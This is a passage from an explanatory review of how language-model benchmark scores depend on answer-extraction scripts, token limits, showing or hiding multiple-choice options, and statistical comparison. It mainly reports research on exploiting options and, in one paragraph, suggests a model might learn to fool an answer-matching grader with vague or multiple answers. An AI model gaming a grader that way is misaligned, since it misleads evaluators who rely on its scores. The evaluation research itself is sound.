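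To isolate the effect of the first rule, Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K once and scored the saved text in three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%. A looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%, perhaps because an equals sign often comes before an intermediate result.

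### Five ways to read a response

| Method | How it works | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | A script searches for set phrases, or for the last letter or number | Almost nothing | Misses unexpected wording, or takes a letter from the middle of the reasoning |
| Constrained decoding | The software lets the model write only permitted answers | Control over the model's choice of tokens | Forces an answer when the model has none, and prevents reasoning if applied from the start |
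| Second request | The evaluator returns the response to the model and asks for just the letter | Another model run per question | The model may give a new answer instead of repeating its first |
| Trained classifier | A small model compares the response with the correct answer | Labelled examples and some training, then very little | Less reliable on unfamiliar or unfinished responses |
| Language model as judge | A general model extracts the answer or marks the response | A model run per response, often of a large model | May repair a wrong answer, and depends on the prompt and the model chosen |

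Evaluators often combine these methods. Kojima and colleagues, for example, sent the model a second request and then used a script to read its reply. Most pattern matching uses regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings of text.

### A scorer that didn't fit the prompt

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. Its scorer took the first character of the response as the answer or, if that wasn't a valid letter, looked for a letter alone on a line. Four of the prompts led to direct answers. A fifth told the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line. Responses to this prompt tended to open with words such as "The" or "Let", and most gave the letter inside a sentence, so the scorer found no answer and marked them wrong.

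Karmakar and Chatterjee then extracted answers from the same reasoning in two other ways. In the first, they searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and then for a lone letter in the last 150 characters. In the second, they added "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and let the model write only A, B, C or D. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct prompts, average | Reasoning, first character | Reasoning, pattern search | Reasoning, constrained letter |
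|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Average | 79.6 | 14.2 | 75.5 | 80.8 |

Changing only how the answer was read raised average accuracy by 61 points with the pattern search and 67 with the constrained letter. The first-character scores are all well below the 25% chance level, which should make an evaluator suspect the scorer. A smaller fault could go unnoticed. If a model is right 90% of the time and the scorer misses half its correct answers, the score is a plausible 45%.

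The two repairs differ most for Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of its responses repeated a letter over and over or ran into the 256-token limit, and the pattern search then picked up an early letter. The constrained letter avoided this problem, but if the reasoning stopped halfway, the model had to give an answer before its reasoning had reached one. The method also returns a letter for every question, so its results don't show how many responses were unfinished.

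### Strict formats and free reasoning

An evaluator could avoid such trouble by asking for only a letter, but a model that isn't trained to reason first then can't reason before answering. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, measured both sides of this trade-off on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared automatic extraction with human readings using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 100 is perfect. Regular expressions scored 97.9 when the prompt fixed the answer format and 84.3 when it asked for chain-of-thought. On science and mathematics questions, however, accuracy was 2.5 points higher when the models could answer in free text than when the prompt fixed the format.

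The usual compromise is to let the model reason freely and specify only the format of its last line. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested this on 36 open-weight models and 15 tasks, using prompts that told the model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. For reference labels, they had a large language model, Nemotron-Super, judge whether each response was correct. Human annotators agreed with it on 97.5% of 3,212 responses. The study also found that a strict answer-only format lowered accuracy on mathematics.

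Even with this instruction, the script often found no answer. These are the failure rates for six of the models, in percent (AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students):

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 98.4 | 97.8 | 40.6 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 8.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
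| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |

Larger models generally followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B did far worse on mathematics than Llama-3 8B. The script's score for the 70B model on MATH was 73 points below the model's accuracy according to the reference labels, so most of the answers the script missed were right. Some failures on the harder tests probably come from the 2,048-token response limit, which long solutions can easily reach.

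A low failure rate doesn't guarantee a fair score, because the extracted text may still not match the answer key. Falcon-3 7B correctly answered 45 but wrapped the number in typesetting commands, so the comparison failed. Across the multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points below its reference accuracy. Missing answers caused only 0.5 points of this loss, and failed matches caused the rest. Qwen-3 4B lost 3.2 points, so pattern matching understated the larger model's advantage by about 20 points.

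These errors also changed the rankings. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B fell an average of 17.6 places among the 36 models. Gemma-3 4B rose 6.2 places because other models lost points, while its own score hardly changed. Llama-3 70B fell 13.3 places on mathematics.

### Having a model read the response

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues proposed replacing pattern matching with a small classifier of 210 million parameters. It reads the question, the response and the correct answer, and estimates the probability that the response is right. The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference labels, in percent. In the last column, the classifier graded only the responses in which pattern matching had found no answer.

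| Tasks | Pattern matching | Classifier | Pattern matching, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Answers taken from a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 89.9 |

The combination takes little compute but improves little on pattern matching alone, because many of the errors come from responses where the script extracted something that didn't match, and those responses are never sent to the classifier.

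The classifier took about 20 hours of graphics-processor time to train on a million labelled responses, and it marks a response in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. For multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, 100,000 examples and two hours were enough. However, its training labels came from the same model as the reference labels, so it may have learned that model's mistakes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for estimating agreement with humans, which assumes that the two sets of errors are independent:

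agreement with humans = (2r − 1) × agreement with labels + (1 − r)

Here r is the rate at which humans agree with the labels. With r = 0.975, the multiple-choice figures become 95.3% for the classifier and 86.9% for pattern matching. The independence assumption is doubtful for the classifier, but the 8-point gap is large enough that the classifier's advantage is very likely real. The classifier was much less reliable on OLMo-3 32B's answers to GPQA, where it agreed with the labels only 77.7% of the time. The script had found no answer in about half of those responses.

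A general language model can do the same job without special training if it is capable enough. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-3 14B agreed with the labels 99.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for Qwen-3 0.6B and only 65.4% for JudgeLM 33B, a model built for grading. Letting the judge reason before its verdict did not help, and judges with more than about 10 billion parameters did little better than those of that size.

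Some evaluators use a language model only to extract the answer and leave the marking to a script. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), people checked a sample of the extractions and found 95% to 99% of them accurate, depending on the task. The study then used this sample to correct its scores statistically for extraction errors.

An extractor may also change the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a task in which models had to join the last letters of several words. The models often put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and an extractor that removed them could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Molfese and colleagues found that extractors sometimes solved the question themselves. The two specialised extraction models they tested detected only 1.9% and 10.9% of self-contradictory responses. Withholding the question should make it harder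 for an extractor to solve, and may reduce the extractor's accuracy only slightly. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their classifier without the question, agreement on multiple-choice tasks fell by only 0.4 points.

### What unreadable answers do to a score

Most scripts count an unreadable response as wrong. If being unreadable has nothing to do with being correct, then

score = true accuracy × (1 − unreadable rate)

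A model with a true accuracy of 80% and 5% unreadable responses therefore scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. A second model with the same true accuracy but 1% unreadable responses scores 79.2% and appears 3.2 points better.

Leaving out the unreadable responses would restore the 80% in this case, since 76 / 95 = 0.80. But the readable responses may not be typical of the rest. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, includes a case in which Gemma-4 gave only two readable responses out of 1,000, both correct. Its accuracy is 0.2% with the unreadable responses counted as wrong and 100% with them left out, and neither figure is a good measure of its knowledge of cybersecurity.

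Differences in how often a script can extract the answer can also look like effects of the prompt. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a script failed to extract the answer from 19.5% of responses when the prompt had no solved examples and 76% when it had five. For Llama 3.3 70B, extraction errors lowered the score by about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the real decline of 0.27. The model ranked last in the uncorrected results, although it was the best model without examples.

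*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested the effect of compressed language and found the opposite problem, an apparent gain in accuracy. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the script could extract answers from only 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary responses. The share was 38.7 percentage points higher for its compressed responses. Part of the accuracy gain therefore came from more successful extraction on short text. The study did not report gains where the script had extracted answers from less than 95% of the ordinary responses. This sensible rule affected 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

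### When the reasoning runs out of tokens

A truncated response, one that stopped because it reached the token limit, may contain no answer for an extractor to find. Verma measured the effect on GSM8K by changing only the limit for Qwen3-8B:

| Token limit | Responses truncated (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.2 |

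With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.6% were marked correct. At least a tenth of all responses must therefore have given the correct answer before the limit cut them off. Because a truncated response can still contain a readable answer, an evaluator needs both the truncation rate and the unreadable rate. With thinking mode on, accuracy at the same limit was only 8.4%.

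Truncation also breaks the assumption behind the simple formula, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions, of which the model can solve 720, and 200 hard ones, of which it can solve 80. Its true accuracy is 80%. The token limit cuts off 50 responses, all to hard questions, and 20 of those would have been right. Counting the truncated responses as wrong gives 780 out of 1,000, or 78%, while leaving them out gives 780 out of 950, or 82.1%. With truncated responses counted as wrong, overall accuracy falls less than in the earlier example, because many of the lost answers would have been wrong. But accuracy on the hard questions drops from 40% to 30%, and a test of only hard questions would show that 10-point drop in its overall score. A model that answers briefly would lose no points, so the limit also reduces the measured benefit of reasoning.

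A token limit that is harmless on one benchmark can be harmful on another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave eight open-weight models up to 32,768 tokens per response. This limit truncated under 1% of responses on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but up to about 11% on the harder AIME problems. Reasoning models had the highest truncation rates.

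The hardest questions don't always produce the longest responses. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning on puzzles grew longer with complexity up to a point, then shortened, even though the models were far below their token limits. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens at the easiest level and 54,800 at the hardest. Truncation may therefore be most common on questions of moderate difficulty. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observed this when GPT-5 added binary numbers at medium effort. Between 3% and 25% of its responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format, mostly at intermediate sizes. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some of those sizes by as much as 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Truncation on moderately difficult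 questions can lower the score more than truncation on the hardest ones, because the model is more likely to have been able to solve them.

Sometimes the required answer is too long for the model's output limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that this affected the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves to solve with N disks. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks would take roughly 328,000 tokens. The models could write a short program that generates the moves, but a scorer that requires the full list gives no credit for it. The comment concedes that models often stopped before reaching any actual limit, so truncation alone doesn't explain those failures.

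### Checks before trusting a score

The unreadable rate belongs next to every accuracy figure, as in Althoubi's results, reported separately for each model and prompt. It is most useful when the evaluator divides it into truncated responses, refusals and badly formatted answers, because these need different remedies. The rate also bounds the score. If the script reads all the other responses correctly, a score of 76% with 5% unreadable means between 76% and 81% of the responses were right or would have been if finished. These bounds don't account for misread answers, which caused nearly all of Qwen-3 32B's losses on multiple-choice tasks.

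Finding misread answers requires reading a sample by hand, including responses that the script marked right and some of the longest ones. A hundred responses is a reasonable start, but a random sample of 100 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a language model checked 100 extracted answers and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. The resulting estimate of 98% to 99% extraction accuracy is plausible, but it holds only if the language model missed no errors in the 85 answers that nobody read.

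Rescoring the saved text with a second extractor shows which responses to check. In the cybersecurity audit, one prompt asked for a severity code on the final line, while the benchmark's own script took the last code anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the cases in which at least one of them found a code. The second extractor should be of a different kind, such as a language model alongside a regular expression, because two similar scripts may miss the same answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) rescored its results with a stricter version of its own script. Among the 957 cases that the stricter script could label, 5.75% changed category. It couldn't label another 663, mostly long responses, so the check gave the least information about the responses most likely to cause extraction errors.

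All of this requires the full text of every response. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend saving it and publishing the exact scoring rule. Anyone can then rescore the results without running the model again. A token limit that was too low requires a new run, so the limit is best chosen beforehand on a small, separate set of questions. Verma advises raising it until almost no responses are truncated and the score stops rising, and repeating this for each model, task and reasoning mode.

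## What the model gains from seeing the options

A multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer, so the model only has to pick it out from a few wrong ones, which can be much easier than producing it. A high score may therefore overstate how well the model would do in the many uses where it isn't given options.

### Finding an answer without solving the problem

The simplest way for a model to use the options is to guess among them. If it can rule out two of the four options as wrong, its chance of guessing right rises from 25% to 50%.

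A model can also work backwards from the options. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-ME*, a test of microeconomics, give an example in which a wallet maker must decide how much extra capital to invest. The direct solution is to write profit as a function of the investment, differentiate it and solve the resulting equation. GPT-4o instead put each option into the profit function and took the one with the highest result:

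| Extra capital | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit | 7.10 | 7.01 | 6.64 | 6.97 |

The researchers spot-checked correct responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on profit maximisation, and all of them used this method. It requires a list of candidate answers but no calculus. When GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, close to chance. None of the models tested in free text got more than 10% right.

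Seeing the options can also help a model correct a near miss. If a rounding error leads the model to 0.46 instead of 0.44, a free-text marker will probably reject the answer, but a model that sees the list can choose 0.44. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) observed this in about 1% of the flawed responses from one small model.

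Finally, the way the options are written can give the answer away. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

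### Measuring the gain

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 25 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and MATH. They varied what the model saw before and after it reasoned:

| Setup | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple-choice | Question and options | Nothing more |
| Free-text answering | Question | Nothing more |
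| Options afterwards | Question | Options |
| Options only | Options | Nothing more |

To ask the same questions with and without options, they removed multiple-choice questions that referred to their options, such as those containing "which of the following". For most of the benchmarks that had no options, they used existing multiple-choice versions, whose wrong options came from incorrect answers given by 60 open models.

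Some of the gain from options is plain guessing. Let A_FT be the model's free-text accuracy and A_MC its accuracy with k options. If the options only allowed it to guess at random on the questions it couldn't solve in free text, it would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. The measure E is the amount by which A_MC exceeds this, which can be written as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

With k = 4, A_MC = 0.90 and A_FT = 0.60, E is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. The two scores differ by 30 percentage points. Guessing accounts for 10 of these, and something else must account for the other 20.

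Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. An earlier version of the paper gave 20 to 30 points. Nearly every model did better with options than guessing could explain.

Among reasoning models, however, E did not rise with size, and the three highest values came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that did better in free text had less room to improve. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, so its E on four-option questions could not exceed 0.17 even with a perfect multiple-choice score. A low E for a strong model is therefore weak evidence that it does not use the options.

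Choosing the option nearest a wrong answer explains only part of what models gain from seeing the options. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had picked the option closest to its free-text answer about 23% of the time. Some conventional models did this much more often, such as Gemma 3 12B at 86%.

Raman and colleagues also tried to separate what a model gets from the options alone from what it gains by using them together with the question. Let A_O be its accuracy with options only, and A_S the share of questions it solved either in free text or by choosing an option after reasoning. They then calculated

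(A_MC − A_O) − (A_S − 1/k)

If A_MC is 0.90, A_O is 0.35 and A_S is 0.70 on four-option questions, the result is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. They applied this to the conventional models and to Qwen3 models with thinking switched off for the final choice. All but one model had a positive result, and the Qwen3 models had the highest. A model can often solve the same questions it could have answered from the options alone, so the subtraction probably removes too much. This makes positive results fairly convincing.

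The options also affect what an evaluator can learn from a model's mistakes. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a summary of the study for a 2026 conference, adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the error it made. The summary gives the number of models as 27.

### How much of the gap comes from the marking

Raman and colleagues scored free-text answers with a strict script, which required the model to put its final answer in a marked box. For numbers, the script rounded the answer key to the number of decimal places in the model's answer and required an exact match, so an answer of 3.14159 counted as wrong if the key was 3.14. The script could also recognise equivalent formulas, but not different phrases with the same meaning. Raman and colleagues compared the two formats only on questions that suited this kind of extraction, which should have avoided some of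 these errors but not all. A model choosing from a list would not lose points to any of them.

The choice of questions may also widen the gap. The filter searched for certain phrases and checked that each question ended in a full stop or a question mark. It kept 62.8% of the questions in one suite of benchmarks and 7,130 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. But it didn't check that each question had only one right answer. The question "Name a metal that conducts electricity well." would pass, and a model that answered "silver" would be marked wrong if the answer key listed "copper".

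*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* avoids both problems. Two people checked that each question was specific enough to answer without options and had a unique answer, and a language model then judged whether each response meant the same as the answer key. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy still fell by more than 20 points without options, and the best models scored 60%. For a model that drops from 80% to 60% on four-option questions, E is 0.10, so guessing explains half of the drop. This suggests the gap is real but that strict marking and loose filtering may account for some of the 30 to 40 points. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so comparing them can't show how much.

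Wording is less likely to explain the gap in mathematics, because software can check whether two expressions are equal. Qwen2.5-7B solved about half of the hardest MATH problems in free text and scored much higher with options. The study measured how well the two sets of marks agreed, question by question, using Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The value was only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model was right only with options.

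The older models that Song and colleagues tested gained much less from options. On 300 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% in free text and 83.7% with five options. Random guessing would add the same 4.1 points, so E is zero. E is also about zero for Gemma 7B and slightly negative for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The scores may be a little lower because one of the five options was always "Something else", which was never correct in this version of the test. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 48.0% to 10.7% with options, although its reasoning was correct about as often as before, so a very small model can lose more by having to select an option than it gains from seeing the list.

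### Answering with the question hidden

If a model beats chance when it sees only the options, the options must contain useful information. In Raman and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance this way. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where chance is 50%.

Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Every model scored well above chance when it saw only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model saw the question, but in only 15 when it didn't. With the options alone, raising GPT-5 Mini's effort setting made its reasoning much longer but its accuracy only slightly higher.

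They then sorted the strategies in 180 reasoning texts from three models on ARC. Some were superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common, or worked out what the question probably was. When models tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real question's meaning in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

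The written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had seen the questions in training. But the reasoning did mention clues that the researchers had planted in the options, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from it more than 90% of the time. If the reasoning is broadly accurate, answering correctly without the question often takes knowledge of the subject, so an options-only score of 40% doesn't mean that 40 points of the ordinary score are undeserved.

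The effect varies greatly between models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question from the options alone, in eight random orders, and the study removed those it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored only 20.4% from the options alone. The table shows other models' scores in percent. The third column is the score a model would get just from its preference for certain letters.

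| Model | Accuracy, question hidden | Expected from letter preference | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B seems to beat chance, but it chose A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct on 29%. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini show that removing the questions one model can guess doesn't stop stronger models from guessing some of the rest.

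Reasoning doesn't explain the differences. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,363 tokens per question and still scored close to chance. On a sample of 400 questions, instructing Sonnet to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when the prompt included the question. Without the question, the increase from 34.3% to 38.8% was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6 always reasons, so the study couldn't test it without reasoning.

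Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the questions had been public since July 2024. The study tested for it by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions blind. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main cause, although the study had no equally strong model trained before the questions came out.

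### Harder options and better-written ones

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, partly to make guessing harder. To compare the two, Raman and colleagues rescaled options-only accuracy A_O to (k × A_O − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. An accuracy of 32.5% with four options and 19% with ten both become 0.10. Most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but conventional models still scored about 0.05 to 0.10 there. Reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro's options than conventional models did on MMLU's.

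*Answer Matching* suggests the opposite, that longer lists of options reveal more about the answer. It trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, and the model reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.19 and 0.34 on the same scale. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and a trained model can probably learn to recognise its style. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options, or 0.14. The trained score shows how much information the options contain, which can be more than an ordinary model uses.

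Rewriting the wrong options can also overcorrect. The legal study replaced them with correct answers to other questions, and Sonnet's accuracy without seeing the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance means the options still contain a clue, which now points away from the right answer.

If the options mean nothing without the question, a model can't find clues in their wording. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the question lists several statements and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". Shown only these options, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. However, when the question is visible, a model can still guess or eliminate combinations.

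### When options lower the score

Options can also make a reasoning model less accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. One of its benchmarks, HiToM, has stories in which characters move objects and deceive each other. Removing the options raised accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but lowered it from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning.

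One HiToM question asks where a pumpkin really is and lists 15 places. If all the questions had 15 options, E for DeepSeek-R1 would be about −0.16. The study's explanation is that the models stopped following the story and searched for reasons to support one option or another. Its examples of their reasoning fit this account.

Showing the options may have lowered accuracy partly by making the reasoning too long to finish before the response was cut off. The study limited responses to 2,048 tokens where possible, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6% with the options visible.

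### Showing the options after the reasoning

An evaluator can let the model reason about the question before showing it the options, then ask it to match its answer to one of them. This prevents the model from working backwards from the options, and a script can still mark the final letter. This method requires a second request for each question.

But the matching step can fail. Raman and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 32B reached the right answer in free text and then selected a wrong option 67.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% for DeepSeek-R1 32B. To avoid penalizing models for this, they counted a question as solved if either answer was right. The matching step can instead inflate a reasoning model's score, because the model can reason again once it sees the options. By this count, reasoning models did even better than with ordinary multiple-choice prompts. The method therefore works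 best when the evaluator can switch off reasoning for the matching step.

It also requires questions that lead to one of the listed answers. The theory-of-mind study combined it with a rule that cut off overlong reasoning. Accuracy improved on HiToM but not on two other benchmarks, where the questions were more open. One question is why a girl smiles at another girl. A model could think of many plausible reasons that aren't listed and then have to choose between options that don't fit its reasoning.

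### Replacing the right option

Another test replaces the correct answer with "No other option is correct". A model that relies on recognising the answer or trying out candidates should then do worse. Raman and colleagues replaced the right option in one out of every k questions, where k is the number of options, and a random wrong option in the rest, so a model that always chose the new option would score only at chance.

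When the question was hidden, replacing an option cut the reasoning models' lead over conventional models from 12.6 to 5.3 points. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, and their reasoning often treated the question as a trick. When models reasoned about the question before seeing the altered options, most scored 2 to 15 points below their ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. The replacement may not explain the whole drop, because the point at which models saw the options also changed.

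A drop on this test doesn't prove that a model was exploiting the options. Song and colleagues made "Something else" the right choice on all 300 GSM8K problems and had people check the reasoning. The results are in percent:

| Model | Free-text accuracy | Chose "Something else" | Reasoning correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 97.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 19.0 | 76.7 |
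| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 2.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0 | 5.3 | 42.0 |

GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but rarely chose the right option. Some models kept recalculating to try to reach one of the listed numbers. GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes chose the right option, "Something else", because faulty reasoning had led it to an unlisted number. The test is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator also checks the free-text answers.

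### Marking free answers against a reference

*Answer Matching* tests the most direct remedy, which is to remove the options and have a language model, the matcher, compare each free-text answer with the answer key. On MATH, even the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed almost perfectly with the exact checker (Scott's pi of 0.97). The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 when it judged the answers without it. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the best matchers agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

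Two other methods in the study also hid the full list. In one, the model judged each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. Average accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but pi was only 0.43 because the method often marked different questions as correct. The other, likelihood scoring, had a pi of 0.07, so it was almost useless for predicting which problems the model could solve in free text. Likelihood scoring allows no reasoning, which probably explains much of the disagreement on hard mathematics.

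Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost about as much in total as multiple-choice testing, or less, because the models wrote longer responses when given options. They often solved the problem, reached an answer that wasn't listed, and then tried again or checked each option.

The larger drawback is that requiring a unique answer removed more than half of the questions, leaving 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Marking questions with several right answers requires a list of all of them, and tasks such as translation need another kind of marking.

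A model might also learn to fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several at once. The study didn't test this, but it suggests reporting multiple-choice accuracy as well, because a model that does well only under answer matching may be exploiting the matcher.

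## How far the scores move, and for which models and tasks

Two elicitation methods rarely give the same score. Before explaining a gap between them, an evaluator should check that it is larger than the gaps produced by chance and by rewording the prompt within a single method.

### Telling a real gap from noise

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions under methods A and B, with these results:

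| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 90 |
| A wrong | 50 | 210 |

Method A scores 74% and method B scores 70%. The 860 questions on which both methods succeed or both fail add nothing to the 4-point gap, which comes entirely from the other 140. Let b be the number of questions that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

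standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is roughly how far the gap would typically move if the evaluator drew another 1,000 questions of the same kind. Here it is √(140 − 1.6) / 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. The true gap probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one, which is between about 1.6 and 6.4 points.

Someone who has only the two scores must treat them as if they came from separate sets of questions. With the accuracies written as fractions p and q, the standard error is then

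√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

The second formula gives 2.0 points, which widens the range to about 0 to 8. It overstates the uncertainty here because A and B tend to get the same questions right. If their correct answers were unrelated, both would be right on about 518 questions instead of 650, and the paired formula would also give 2.0 points.

Published results rarely include the model's answer to each question, so readers usually have to use the larger figure. For scores near 70%, that figure is about 0.5 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198.

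Gaps on tests with different numbers of options also need rescaling before anyone compares them. The usual correction, which Raman and colleagues applied to options-only accuracy, is

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the corrected score is the share of questions it knows. For questions with k options, the correction divides any gap, and its standard error, by 1 − 1/k. For example, Lee and colleagues found that letter scoring gave results 26.5 points higher than likelihood scoring on ARC-Easy, which has four options, and 17.8 points lower on PIQA, which has two. After correction, the gaps are nearly equal in size, at 35.3 and 35.6 points.

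### How much wording moves a score

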